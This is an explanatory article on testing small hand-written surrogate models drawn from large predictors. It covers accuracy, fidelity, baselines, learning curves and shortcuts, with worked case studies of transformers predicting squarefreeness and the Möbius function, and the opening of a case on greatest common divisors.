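# Small hand-written models drawn from large predictors: what their held-out performance can and cannot show

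## How a large predictor is turned into a small model, and the three questions a test can answer

Many systems that predict outcomes from data, such as whether a patient will fall ill or which of two products a shopper will pick, contain millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. The predictions may be good, but nobody can work out the reasons for them by reading the parameters. To study such a system, researchers can examine it (the reference model), form a hypothesis about what it relies on, and write that hypothesis by hand as a surrogate, a much smaller model with so few inputs or parameters that a person can read it in full. They then test the surrogate on held-out data, examples that nobody used to fit a model or to choose its form.

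A good score on that test can mean that the surrogate predicts the outcomes well, that it reproduces the reference model's predictions, including the mistakes, or that it correctly describes the real-world process that produces the outcomes. Any one of these can be true without the others.

The idea goes back to about 1995, when Mark Craven and Jude Shavlik published a method for extracting decision trees, which are chains of yes-or-no questions, from trained neural networks. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI systems, lists 34 works, the earliest from 1995, that judge a surrogate by comparing its outputs with those of the large model. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the standard recipe, in which an algorithm trains the small model to mimic the large one. With a hand-written surrogate, a person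 instead commits to the model's form beforehand, so its success or failure is evidence for or against a particular idea.

### The procedure on an invented example

Suppose a city library wants to predict which loans will come back late. It has records of 60,000 past loans, with 200 facts about each, such as the title, the branch, the due date and the borrower's history. Of these loans, 40% came back late. The library's analysts use 40,000 loans for training and 10,000 for exploration, and hold out the last 10,000 for testing.

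They first train a neural network, the reference model, on the 40,000 loans. A program adjusts the network's parameters a little at a time to bring its predictions closer to what happened.

Next they look for what the network relies on. In probing, they record the network's internal activity for each loan and train a small classifier to predict one fact from it, such as whether the borrower's previous loan was late. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present inside the network, but the network may not use it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) warn in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probes detect correlations in the internal activity, not causes.

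Attribution methods give each input a share of the credit for a prediction. For images, the result is a heat map. In *Deep learning-based selection of human sperm with high DNA integrity* (2019), McCallum, Riordon and colleagues trained a network to estimate DNA damage in a sperm cell from a microscope image. Their heat maps put most of the weight on the inside of the cell's head and some on stray tails and debris.

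The analysts can also blank out one fact and see how the predictions change. For example, accuracy on the exploration loans might fall from 70% to 63% without the borrower's previous loan, fall to 66% without the fact that the due date falls in the school holidays, and not change without the title. This is stronger evidence than a probe gives, because the analysts have changed something and seen an effect. However, an altered input may describe a case that could not exist. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, altered five numerical features of census records at random, a common way of testing what a model responds to. About 73% of the altered records broke a physical constraint, for instance by giving someone a negative capital gain, and preserving the correlations between the features did not help.

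Finally, they read the network's errors. If it wrongly labels loans as late mostly in July and August, the season probably affects its output.

From this, the analysts hypothesize that the network's predictions depend mainly on whether the borrower's previous loan was late and whether the due date falls in the school holidays. Their surrogate is a one-line rule that predicts a loan will be late if either is true, and on time otherwise.

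The analysts now test both models on the last 10,000 loans, which they had held back. Holding them back matters for both models. Liang (2025) explains in a survey of the subject, *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, that a flexible network can memorise its training examples and then do badly on new ones. A one-line rule cannot memorise much, but the analysts may have tried forty rules before choosing this one, and the best of forty scores is partly due to luck. Here are the surrogate's results.

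| Previous loan late? | Due in the holidays? | Loans | Came back late | Surrogate's prediction | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 5,000 | 1,000 | On time | 4,000 |
| No | Yes | 2,000 | 1,200 | Late | 1,200 |
| Yes | No | 2,000 | 1,100 | Late | 1,100 |
| Yes | Yes | 1,000 | 700 | Late | 700 |
| All | | 10,000 | 4,000 | | 7,000 |

The surrogate's accuracy, the share of its predictions that match the true outcomes, is 70%. The network, with its 200 inputs, also gets 70%.

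### What to compare the score with

Someone who predicts "on time" for every loan is right 60% of the time. The score of this trivial strategy is the baseline, and the surrogate's 70% beats it by 10 percentage points. If only 5% of loans were repaid late, the same strategy would score 95%.

The ceiling is the best score any model could reach from the given inputs. The table shows the ceiling for the surrogate's two inputs. A model with only these inputs can't distinguish between loans in the same row, so it does best by predicting the more common outcome in each row. The surrogate already does this, so its 70% is the ceiling, and any improvement has to come from new inputs.

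Liang calls this a lookup table. To avoid inflating its score, researchers fill the table from one part of the data and score it on another, as *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) describes. The table needs many examples of each distinct input. With all 200 facts included, hardly any two loans are alike, so the table has nearly as many rows as there are loans, and the ceiling stays unknown. Researchers then often use the score of their best flexible model in place of the ceiling.

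That substitution can flatter a surrogate. Liang describes a measure called completeness, the share of the gap between baseline and ceiling that a model closes:

completeness = (baseline error − model error) / (baseline error − lowest possible error)

The surrogate's error is 30% and the baseline's is 40%. If the best accuracy achievable from all 200 facts were 75%, the lowest possible error would be 25% and the surrogate's completeness would be 10/15, or 67%. When the network's accuracy is used as the ceiling instead, the lowest error is 30% and completeness is 100%. A surrogate that ties with the network therefore scores as complete even if both fall well short of the true ceiling.

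Accuracy also doesn't measure a model's confidence. The surrogate can report a probability for each loan, equal to the share of loans in that row that were repaid late in the training data (assuming the shares there are the same). AUC (area under the curve) is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half, and 0.5 is chance. For example, if two late loans score 0.70 and 0.55 and two punctual ones score 0.60 and 0.20, the late loan has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. The surrogate's AUC over all 10,000 loans is 0.72.

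Log loss penalises misplaced confidence. For each case, it is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.70 for "late" scores 0.36 if the book is late and 1.20 if it is not. A forecast of 0.99 that turns out wrong scores 4.6. The surrogate's mean log loss is 0.58, compared with 0.67 for giving every loan the average probability of 0.40.

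All these figures come from a sample, and another 10,000 loans would give slightly different ones. A 95% confidence interval is a range computed so that, if the assumptions hold, it contains the true value in 95% of samples. *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* (Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from Portuguese schools, where each extra point in Portuguese went with 0.77 extra points in mathematics, with an interval from 0.63 to 0.91. For the surrogate's 70% on 10,000 loans, the interval is about 69% to 71%. On 100 loans it would be 61% to 79%, which only just excludes the baseline. Because the interval is so wide on a small test set, equal scores there are weak evidence that two models are equally good.

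### Learning curves

When no lookup table can give the ceiling, researchers often look at how the score grows with training time, usually counted in passes through the same data, or with the amount of data. To plot the score against the amount of data, the analysts train separate fresh networks on 1,600, 10,000 and 40,000 loans and score each. Researchers call both plots "learning curves", but the review *The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) uses that name only for the plot against data and calls the plot against time a training curve. A plateau is a stretch of either curve with no visible gain, and it can have several causes.

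For the curve over data, the usual fit is

score(N) = L − a·N^(−b)

where N is the number of training examples, and a and b are positive numbers estimated from the measured scores. As N grows, the term a·N^(−b) shrinks towards zero and the score approaches L. Say the library's network follows this curve with L = 0.72, a = 4 and b = 0.5. It scores 62% with 1,600 loans, 68% with 10,000 and 70% with 40,000, and would reach 71% with 160,000. Every fourfold increase in data halves the remaining distance to L.

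Li, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Physical determinants of reliable RNA–ligand binding prediction revealed by P-RISE*, fit exactly this formula and call L the asymptotic performance limit. L depends on the kind of model as well as the problem, so it is not necessarily the best that any model could do. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, splits a model's avoidable error into a part due to too little data, which shrinks as N grows, and a part due to what this class of model cannot express, which does not shrink. The library's two-fact surrogate would stay at 70% with a billion loans, even if a better model could use the other 198 facts to score higher.

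The value of L also depends on which formula is fitted. Viering and Loog report that a power law with an offset, the form used above, often fits well. But in one study they review, covering 121 datasets, an exponential curve fitted best in 64 cases and the power law in 13. McCallum and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve to their results on 1,064 sperm images and concluded that more images would not improve the network substantially. However, an S-shaped curve levels off by construction, all the images came from six donors, and the network did much less well on images taken four months later. The plateau is therefore evidence only about adding more images of the same kind, and McCallum and colleagues write that a clinical tool would need samples from thousands of people.

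The shape of the curve is also weak evidence about the model's internals. Novikov shows this with a learner that masters each situation the first time it comes up. If all situations are equally common, the unmastered share falls exponentially. If the k-th most common situation has a probability proportional to k^(−(1+β)), with a long tail of rare situations, the unmastered share falls as N^(−β/(1+β)), a power law. The same learner can therefore produce either curve, depending on the mix of situations. Novikov also derives power laws from two other sources and finds them practically impossible to tell apart in real data.

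### Accuracy and fidelity

The library's surrogate and its network are each right on 70% of the held-out loans. The surrogate's fidelity is the share of those loans on which the two make the same prediction. Given these accuracies, it could be anywhere from 40%, if they are never wrong on the same loan, to 100%.

Let x be the share of loans that both models get right. Each model is right on 70% of the loans, so the surrogate alone is right on 0.7 − x of them, and the network alone is right on another 0.7 − x. Both are wrong on the remaining 1 − x − 2(0.7 − x) = x − 0.4. None of these shares can be negative, so x lies between 0.4 and 0.7. There are only two possible answers, so the models also agree when both are wrong. In total, they agree on x + (x − 0.4) = 2x − 0.4 of the loans, which can be anything from 40% to 100%.

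| Both right | Only surrogate right | Only network right | Both wrong | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 30% | 0% | 40% |
| 49% | 21% | 21% | 9% | 58% |
| 60% | 10% | 10% | 20% | 80% |
| 70% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 100% |

*The Illusion of Equivalency* (Rababah, Qamar and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models before and after compression, proves the general bounds on how often two models are right together. The 58% in the table is the agreement two models would reach if their errors were independent (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, therefore subtract chance agreement and divide by the largest possible excess over it. An agreement of 80% becomes (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58), or 0.52. When they compared image-recognition networks with people using this measure, the score was close to zero for two of the three kinds of altered picture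 they used. According to *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025), two models of very different accuracy can never score high on this measure.

Fidelity needs a baseline, just as accuracy does. If the network predicts "on time" for 65% of loans, a surrogate that always predicts "on time" has a fidelity of 65%. Burger accounts for this by reporting how much a surrogate reduces disagreement with the reference model, relative to a constant forecast. In an artificial classification task, surrogates written to explain single predictions reduced disagreement by 74% on average over the whole region tested, but by only 26% close to the inputs they were meant to explain. An average can therefore hide poor fidelity where the explanation is needed. Fidelity can also be poor on new kinds of input.

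Two models can give the same answers but differ in what those answers depend on. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, a study of how well one large language model can stand in for another, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models yes-or-no questions about short passages, then deleted the text one sentence at a time. On a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect relation), the typical pair of models scored 0.72 on how strongly they favoured "yes" or "no", but 0.45 on how much each deletion changed that preference. Part of this gap arises because capable models agree on easy answers. Among questions that both models got right, the second score could be higher than the first.

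If a surrogate has parameters to fit, it also matters whether researchers fit them to the true outcomes (here, the library's records) or to the reference model's outputs. Eshbaugh (2025), in *Faithful to What?*, did both with data on medical insurance costs and measured the results by R², the share of the variation that a model accounts for. A linear formula fitted to a neural network's outputs had an R² of 0.92 against those outputs, but only 0.67 against the real costs. A linear formula fitted to the real costs scored 0.78 against them, and the network scored 0.87. Eshbaugh gives no error ranges, but the figures show how a formula that closely matches a network can predict real costs less well than a linear formula fitted directly to those costs.

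A small model fitted to a predictor's outputs can also do better than one fitted to the true labels. *Faithful and Plausible Explanations of Medical Code Predictions* (Wood-Doughty, Cachola and Dredze, 2021) studied a network that assigns 8,922 diagnosis and procedure codes to hospital notes. Linear models fitted to the network's outputs reached an average AUC of 0.90 against the true codes, while linear models fitted to the true codes reached 0.60. A likely reason is that rare codes have few positive examples to learn from, whereas the network gives a graded probability for every note. Burger points out that forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 contain different information but become the same yes-or-no label. The surrogate did worse, however, on the eight codes each model ranked highest for a note, of which 48% were correct for the surrogate and 55% for the model fitted to the true codes.

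### The process in the world

Even if the library's surrogate matched the network on every loan, that would not show whether school holidays make people return books late. The library might have fewer staff in the holidays, so that returned books sit in the drop box for days before anyone logs them. Many books returned on time would then be recorded as late, and the holiday input would predict the records well even if holidays had no effect on when borrowers returned their books.

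This is a shortcut, a dependency that predicts the outcome in the data but is not the process the researcher means to study. Held-out loans do not expose it, because they come from the same records and carry the same fault. Sharkey and colleagues mention image classifiers that recognise a fish by the fingers of the angler holding it. Whether a dependency counts as a shortcut depends on the purpose, so a library that only wants to forecast its own records can reasonably use the holiday input.

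Researchers can check only for the shortcuts they think of. McCallum and colleagues worried that the brightness of an image might reveal the DNA damage. They measured the correlation and found it very low, which rules out brightness but no other shortcut.

A mechanism is the process that produces an output. High fidelity does not establish the mechanism in either the model or the world. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting programs that return the same list for every input but reach it by different steps. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that interpreting a predictive model reveals only associations in the world, unless the researcher adds further assumptions. In their example, Portuguese pupils who did well in language tended to do well in mathematics, which does not show that better language lessons would raise mathematics marks. Li and colleagues adopt a similar rule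 for their work on RNA, proposing a physical mechanism only where separate structural or physical evidence supports it, however well the predictions correlate with experiment.

For the library, such evidence could come from an out-of-distribution test, which uses inputs that differ systematically from the training data. One branch might have a machine that logs each book as soon as it is returned. If loans due in the holidays are no later there than other loans, the holiday input was a shortcut. If they are still later, slow logging cannot be the whole explanation, and the analysts can then test borrowers, for example by moving the due dates of a random half of those loans out of the holidays.

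## The Möbius function: a 10-million-parameter model nearly matched by asking whether a number is even

In number theory, the full process behind an outcome can be written down as an exact definition, which nobody can do for late library books. A researcher can then calculate a surrogate's accuracy instead of estimating it from a sample. In *Studying Number Theory with Deep Learning*, Lowry-Duda (2025) trained neural networks of about 10 million parameters to predict two such outcomes. For one of them, a rule that checks only whether a number is odd or even does almost as well.

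A whole number is squarefree if no square larger than 1 divides it. For example, 30 = 2 × 3 × 5 is squarefree, but 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 is not, because 4 divides it. The Möbius function μ(n) is 0 if n is not squarefree. Otherwise, it is +1 if n has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. So μ(12) = 0, μ(15) = +1 and μ(30) = −1. Its square, μ²(n), is 1 for squarefree numbers and 0 for all others. The obvious way to compute either value is to factor n, and nobody knows a much better method.

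A random whole number has a 3/4 chance of not being divisible by 4, an 8/9 chance of not being divisible by 9, and, for any prime p, a 1 − 1/p² chance of not being divisible by p². Multiplying these probabilities for all primes gives 6/π², so 60.79% of whole numbers are squarefree, and always predicting "squarefree" is right that often. The values +1 and −1 are about equally common, at 30.4% each, so the best constant guess for μ(n) is 0, which is right 39.2% of the time.

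### Hiding the squares

A network that receives n itself can predict very accurately whether n is squarefree without teaching anyone anything. Lowry-Duda paraphrases the mathematician Jordan Ellenberg as saying that such a network has "nearly 100% accuracy and nearly 0% understanding". It gradually learns to recognise multiples of 4, then of 9, then of 25. Labelling those multiples as not squarefree and everything else as squarefree gives an accuracy of about 97%, because most numbers with a square factor have a small one.

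Lowry-Duda replaced n with its remainders on division by each of the first 100 primes, from 2 to 541, to see whether a network could find anything else. Dividing 6 by 2, 3, 5 and 7 leaves remainders 0, 0, 1 and 6, while dividing 12 by the same primes leaves 0, 0, 2 and 5. Both lists start with two zeros because 2 and 3 divide both numbers, but no single remainder shows that 4 divides 12 and not 6.

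The full list still contains the information. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the remainders for a set of different primes determine n, provided n is smaller than the product of those primes. With the primes 2, 3 and 5, whose product is 30, n is found by multiplying the three remainders by 15, 10 and 6, adding the results, and subtracting 30 until the total is below 30. Remainders of 1, 1 and 2 give 15 + 10 + 12 = 37, so n = 7. Lowry-Duda used numbers up to 10 trillion (10^13), for which the first 13 primes are enough, so a model could in principle reach 100% accuracy. But the only apparent way to test for divisibility by 4 is to reconstruct n, and earlier researchers had found that networks struggle to learn even multiplication and remainders.

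The networks were four-layer transformers, the design behind today's language models, which read their input as a sequence of symbols. Lowry-Duda used code by François Charton, whose *Learning the Greatest Common Divisor* (2024) had applied small transformers to another arithmetic problem. The data were 2 million different numbers drawn at random, 1.8 million for training and 200,000 for testing.

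### What the scores contained

Within two epochs, the network for squarefreeness reached 70.64% accuracy and the network for μ(n) reached 50.98%. An epoch here means 100,000 examples, so both networks had seen only about a ninth of the training numbers by then. Lowry-Duda trained variants for many more epochs without improvement.

The networks plateau at about 10 points above the baseline for squarefreeness and 12 points above it for μ(n), far below 100%. The learning curve doesn't show what they learned in those two epochs or why they then stopped improving, but a breakdown of the predictions gives a first clue.

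| Predicted function | True value | Numbers tested | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ²(n) | 0 (not squarefree) | 7,836 | 4,654 (59%) |
| μ²(n) | 1 (squarefree) | 12,164 | 9,473 (78%) |
| μ(n) | −1 | 6,056 | 1,203 (20%) |
| μ(n) | 0 | 7,852 | 6,688 (85%) |
| μ(n) | +1 | 6,092 | 2,305 (38%) |

The network for μ(n) predicted zeros well but +1 and −1 poorly. It correctly identified +1 more often than −1, but its accuracy on each sign could change considerably during training while its overall accuracy stayed similar, as one would expect if it were picking the sign at random.

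Lowry-Duda checked this by training and testing networks only on squarefree numbers, for which the answer is always +1 or −1. The accuracy was again close to 50%. That is well above the 39.2% baseline when there are three possible answers, but no better than guessing when there are two equally common ones. All of the first network's success therefore came from telling squarefree numbers from the rest, and Lowry-Duda went on to study that task alone.

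### The failed explanations

The networks might have learned some part of the Chinese remainder theorem and used it to partly reconstruct n. Lowry-Duda tested this hypothesis by training similar networks on tasks that such a reconstruction would make easy.

- From the remainders for the first 10 primes, they had to output n. They failed completely.
- From the remainders for all 100 primes, they had to tell whether n was below 5 trillion, the middle of the range. They did no better than chance.
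- From the same 100 remainders, they had to find n's remainder on division by 4. They did badly, which surprised Lowry-Duda, since a remainder of 0 would show at once that n is not squarefree.
- With the remainder for 3 left out, they had to work it out from the other 99. They did no better than chance.
- From the remainders for the second hundred primes, 547 to 1223, they had to predict squarefreeness. Again they did no better than chance.

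These were new networks, so their failures are only indirect evidence about the original one. A network might also reconstruct n for one task but not another. The last failure is the most informative because that experiment kept the original task and changed only the primes. The second hundred primes determine n as fully as the first hundred, so a network that reconstructed n should have succeeded with either set. Lowry-Duda therefore took the result as a sign that the original network worked in some other way, and asked which primes mattered most.

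A network given only the remainders for 2 and 3 scored 70.1%, almost the same as the 100-prime network. There are six possible pairs of these remainders, so a lookup table with six rows could do everything this network does.

In a later talk, *Using ML to guide and inspire rigorous computational number theory* (2026), Lowry-Duda described a test on the trained network. Shuffling the inputs had practically no effect on accuracy as long as the remainders for 2, 3 and 5 stayed in place. This is more direct evidence than the score of a new two-input network, because it shows that the original network could score about as well without the other 97 remainders. The network may still have used them, since an input can change many individual predictions and leave the number of correct ones about the same.

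### The parity rule

Once Lowry-Duda suspected the small primes, their effect could be calculated exactly. The published derivation uses generating functions, but the main step also has an elementary proof. Every even squarefree number is twice an odd squarefree number, so the even ones up to a given limit correspond to the odd ones up to half that limit. There are therefore half as many even ones as odd ones, which means two thirds of squarefree numbers are odd and one third are even.

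Half of all numbers are even, which gives

P(squarefree if even) = (1/3 × 0.6079) / (1/2) = 0.405

P(squarefree if odd) = (2/3 × 0.6079) / (1/2) = 0.811

The best guess from parity alone is "squarefree" for odd numbers and "not squarefree" for even ones. It is right for 81.1% of odd numbers and 59.5% of even ones, which averages to 70.26% over all numbers.

This rule is the surrogate, with one input and no parameters to fit. Its accuracy is a theorem about whole numbers, so it needs no held-out data and has no confidence interval. (The 70.26% figure is the limit as the range grows, but the difference at 10 trillion is negligible.) Few surrogates have scores that establish more about the world. As an explanation of what makes a number squarefree, however, the rule is a shortcut. It works because numbers with a square factor are often divisible by 4, and therefore even, but it contains no procedure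 for finding a square factor. In the talk, Lowry-Duda called the association purely correlative and independent of any true algorithm.

The same reasoning extends to other primes. If a prime p divides n, then p² also divides n with probability 1/p, so n escapes with probability 1 − 1/p. Without knowing whether p divides n, the probability of escape was 1 − 1/p². The ratio of the two is p/(p + 1), so learning that p divides n multiplies the probability that n is squarefree by p/(p + 1). Learning that p does not divide n multiplies it by p²/(p² − 1). For any set of known primes,

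P(squarefree) = 6/π² × (product of p/(p + 1) over the primes that divide n) × (product of p²/(p² − 1) over those that do not)

Lowry-Duda's printed formula has 1/(p + 1) in place of p/(p + 1). That must be a slip, because it would give 0.203 for even numbers, half the correct value of 0.405 that appears a few lines earlier.

Applied to 2 and 3, the formula divides the numbers into four groups.

| Divisible by 2? | Divisible by 3? | Share of numbers | Probability of being squarefree | Best guess |
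|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 1/3 | 0.912 | Squarefree |
| No | Yes | 1/6 | 0.608 | Squarefree |
| Yes | No | 1/3 | 0.456 | Not squarefree |
| Yes | Yes | 1/6 | 0.304 | Not squarefree |

The remainder on division by 3 changes the probabilities considerably but never moves one across 0.5, so the best guess still depends only on parity and the best possible accuracy is still 70.26%. The two-input network's 70.1% is within sampling error of that, so its score can't show whether it used the remainder on division by 3.

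Log loss depends on the predicted probabilities, not only on the guesses. The lowest mean log loss a forecaster can reach falls with each additional prime it can use, while its accuracy stays the same.

| Remainders known | Best accuracy | Lowest log loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.79% | 0.670 |
| 2 | 70.26% | 0.580 |
| 2 and 3 | 70.26% | 0.543 |
| 2, 3 and 5 | 70.26% | 0.531 |

Lowry-Duda trained the networks by minimising cross-entropy, or mean log loss. Using the remainders for 3 and 5 would therefore have lowered the training loss, but the reported accuracies for squarefreeness could not show whether the networks used them. The networks' log loss on held-out numbers would be a much better test of which primes they used. A value well below 0.580 would show that a network used more than parity.

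Accuracy begins to rise again with the prime 7. An odd number divisible by 3, 5 and 7 is squarefree with probability 0.443, so the best guess for it changes. Only one number in 210 is odd and divisible by all three, so the change adds only about 0.05 percentage points. For even numbers the guess never changes, whatever the other remainders are, because half of them are multiples of 4 and so the probability that one is squarefree can't exceed 0.5. Lowry-Duda calculated that the best strategy using divisibility by the first 25 primes is 70.34% accurate. The remaining 75 primes can add very little, since the factor p/(p + 1) is close to 1 when p is large.

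A plausible reason for the plateau at 70.64% is that it lies close to the ceiling for any model that uses only whether small primes divide n. A model must reconstruct n in full to get much further, so more training on the same encoding would not help unless the network learned to do this.

The formula also explains the networks' earlier failures. With only the second hundred primes, the smallest multiplier in the formula is 547/548. No number up to 10 trillion has more than four prime factors of that size, so the probability hardly moves from 0.608 and the best guess is always "squarefree". A network that relied on divisibility alone would score exactly the baseline, as Lowry-Duda's did. Similarly, the remainders for other primes give no statistical information about the remainder for 3, or about whether an even number is a multiple of 4. Lowry-Duda obtained these results before having the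 explanation, which makes them good evidence for it.

For μ(n), parity alone gives an accuracy of exactly 50%. For even numbers the best guess is 0, which is right 59.5% of the time, and for odd numbers it is either sign, which is right 40.5% of the time. Here the remainder on division by 3 does matter. An odd multiple of 3 has μ(n) = 0 with probability 0.392 and each sign with probability 0.304, so 0 becomes the better guess, and the accuracy rises to 51.5%. The network's accuracy was 50.98%. With the 20,000 numbers counted in the table of predictions, chance would not easily explain a result that far above 50%, but the result is consistent with 51.5%. This suggests that the network used more than parity.

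### The remaining 0.38 points

The network's 70.64% accuracy is 0.38 points above the parity rule's 70.26%. How likely that gap is to be due to chance depends on how many numbers Lowry-Duda scored. The text describes a test set of 200,000, but the counts in the published table sum to 20,000 for each function and reproduce both reported accuracies (14,127 correct out of 20,000 is 70.64%). The scores therefore probably come from 20,000 numbers.

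The standard error is the typical size of the difference between a score on a random sample and the true accuracy. For an accuracy a on N examples, it is

√(a(1 − a)/N) = √(0.7064 × 0.2936 / 20,000) = 0.0032

or 0.32 points. The gap is then only 1.2 standard errors, and a difference that large arises by chance fairly often. Compared with the 70.34% from 25 primes, the gap shrinks to 0.30 points, less than one standard error. Had the sample been 200,000, the standard error would be 0.10 points and the network would very likely be doing something more than either rule. The reported figure also belongs to the best-performing model, which makes a little good luck more likely.

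A fairer test would score the parity rule on the same 20,000 numbers as the network. The current comparison sets the network's score on one sample against the rule's accuracy on all numbers. If the sample contained unusually many odd squarefree numbers, both models would do well on it, but only the network's reported score would rise. Scoring both on the same sample removes this source of error, because the difference between their scores then depends only on the numbers that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If these make up a share d of the N numbers in the sample, the standard error of the difference is about √(d/N). With a share of 1%, it would be 0.07 percentage points, small enough to determine whether a gap of 0.38 points was real.

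The network and the rule disagree far more often than that. According to the table, the network predicted "squarefree" for 12,655 numbers, or 63% of the sample, of which 9,473 were squarefree and 3,182 were not. The parity rule predicts "squarefree" only for odd numbers, about 10,000 of them, so the two must disagree on at least about 2,655 numbers, 13% of the total. The paired standard error would be 0.26 points at best, which is smaller than 0.32 but still too large to establish whether the network is more accurate than the rule. Of those 2,655 disagreements, the network would have been right on about 1,365 and the rule on about 1,290, a split uneven enough to occur often by chance even if the two were equally accurate.

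We can learn more about the network from these counts than from the gap in accuracy. The surrogate's accuracy is within half a point of the network's, but its fidelity is at most 87%.

A possible reason is that many even numbers are about as likely to be squarefree as not. An even number with no odd prime factor below 70 is squarefree with probability 0.499. Such numbers make up 13% of the total, and a model that labelled them all "squarefree" would lose only 0.04 points of accuracy. A network that followed the general formula imperfectly could therefore differ from the parity rule on thousands of numbers and score just as well. This fits Lowry-Duda's account, in which the network learned how divisibility by many small primes changes the probability, and the parity rule is the simplest case. But the published comparisons are between accuracies, which barely depend on how a model labels those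 numbers. To check the account, a researcher could group the test numbers by their small prime factors and compare the network's predicted probability in each group with the formula's.

Lowry-Duda says that other mathematicians who heard the results tended to think about ways to compute μ(n) from the remainders. That was misleading, because the networks were predicting μ(n), which requires only a statistical association. Lowry-Duda recommends small transformers as "one-sided oracles". If one predicts well, the inputs contain usable information about the output, but if it fails, the information may be missing, the network may be too small, or there may be too little training data. In nearly all the failed experiments above, the information was present, since the remainders determined the answer.

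### Why the sign resists learning

None of the networks could predict the sign of μ(n), and the formula for squarefreeness does not help predict it. *On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) proves that this failure is unavoidable for one idealised kind of training.

In the version closest to Lowry-Duda's experiment, the inputs are the remainders when n is divided by d different primes. Each remainder becomes a point on a circle, like an hour on a clock face, and n is equally likely to be any number below X, the product of the primes. The network is fully connected, so every unit receives input from every unit in the layer before. It can have any width and depth, and its initial parameters are drawn at random from a normal distribution. Training uses noisy gradient descent. At each of T steps, the algorithm computes the direction that most reduces the average squared error,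 caps the contribution of each input at a size R, adds random noise of size τ, and adjusts the parameters. T, R and 1/τ may grow no faster than some fixed power of d.

The error is the squared difference between the network's output and μ(n). A network that always outputs 0 has a mean error of 0.608, the share of numbers that are squarefree. Recognising squarefree numbers does not reduce this error without information about the sign of μ(n), because if +1 and −1 are equally likely, the best output is still 0. Pozdnyakov proves that the probability of beating the all-zero output by more than a fixed power of 1/d falls faster than any power of 1/d as d grows.

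The proof starts from a symmetry. A fully connected network with normally distributed initial parameters has no preferred orientation, so rotating the circles does not change its chances of learning. Adding 1 to n rotates every circle by one position. A training procedure that can learn μ(n) must therefore be equally able to learn μ(n + 1), μ(n + 2) and all the other shifted copies, with the numbers wrapping round at X. Pozdnyakov then asks how much these copies have in common. The alignment, A, is the largest average squared correlation that any single function can have with a randomly chosen copy. If A is tiny, the gradient is almost the same whichever copy is the target, and the noise drowns the difference. The probability of improving on the all-zero output by more than ε is at most about

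(R/2τ) × √(T·A) + A/ε

It remains to show that A is tiny. For this encoding, A is the square of the largest correlation between μ(n) and a regular wave. Harold Davenport proved in 1937 that this correlation shrinks faster than any power of 1/log X. Since log X grows only slightly faster than d, letting the number of steps or the precision grow as a fixed power of d cannot offset the shrinking correlation.

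Pozdnyakov notes that the bounds improve if the generalized Riemann hypothesis, a statement about functions that govern the distribution of primes, is true. Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's AI model Claude have since proved it for the functions that matter here. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports four computer checks of the proof, all without errors. Given this result, a theorem of Baker and Harman limits the largest correlation to about X^(−1/4). For the first 100 primes, X has 220 digits, so the bound is around 10^(−55), ignoring constants the theorem leaves unspecified. No feasible amount of training could exploit a correlation that weak.

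Lowry-Duda's networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. They were transformers, which learn their own representation of each input symbol and so need not respect the symmetry. Lowry-Duda trained them on small batches of examples with a different error measure, and on numbers up to 10^13, a tiny part of the range below X. Pozdnyakov says the results do not cover a transformer of this general kind trained with stochastic gradient descent, and expects, but does not prove, that it would fail too. The theorem also limits only what training can find. A large enough network can compute μ(n) perfectly by imitating the steps of a factoring program, but the kind of training the theorem covers would not find the parameters for it.

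Pozdnyakov proves a similar result for networks that receive the digits of n in a prime base, such as binary. This agrees with Lowry-Duda's report that networks trained on n directly approach 100% accuracy on squarefreeness but reach only about 70% on μ(n). A model that identified squarefree numbers perfectly and guessed the sign at random would score 39.2% + 30.4% = 69.6%.

Burstein, Iosevich and Sant (2026), in *Arithmetic Functions and Learning Theory*, instead prove a lower bound on the amount of data needed to learn a large class of functions that contains the Möbius function. Any method that can learn every member of the class from random examples, whatever their distribution, needs a number of examples proportional to the size of the range. This is because the class contains every possible pattern of signs on a fixed fraction of the squarefree numbers, so seeing some of those signs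 does not help predict the others. As Burstein and colleagues point out, the bound does not apply to learning the Möbius function alone. No such bound could exist, because a program that factors n can compute the function without any examples.

Lowry-Duda ends the 2025 paper with a challenge to train a model that can tell μ(n) = +1 from μ(n) = −1 more than 51% of the time, using only inputs computable in time bounded by a power of log n. Lowry-Duda expects that someone can do it. Pozdnyakov expects that nobody can learn the function "in any meaningful sense", and the theorems don't rule out either view for transformers.

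## Greatest common divisors: a learning curve that levels off and then rises again

Lowry-Duda's networks stopped improving within two epochs, at a level that a calculation can explain. In earlier work, first posted in 2023, Charton trained similar transformers to find greatest common divisors. The transformers' learning curves also leveled off, but some rose again after tens of millions more examples. Charton also found three rules that predict almost all of the transformers' answers, including the wrong ones.

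The greatest common divisor (GCD) of two whole numbers is the largest number that divides both, so the GCD of 12 and 18 is 6. Euclid's algorithm, the usual way to find it, repeatedly replaces the larger number with its remainder on division by the smaller. Charton trained the transformers only on examples, each consisting of two random numbers up to 1 million and their GCD. The standard network had about 34 million parameters. Each epoch used 300,000 newly generated examples, which left almost no chance of memorising answers. The experiment is easy to repeat because it is the first worked example in *Int2Int* (2025), a public software package for training transformers on whole numbers.

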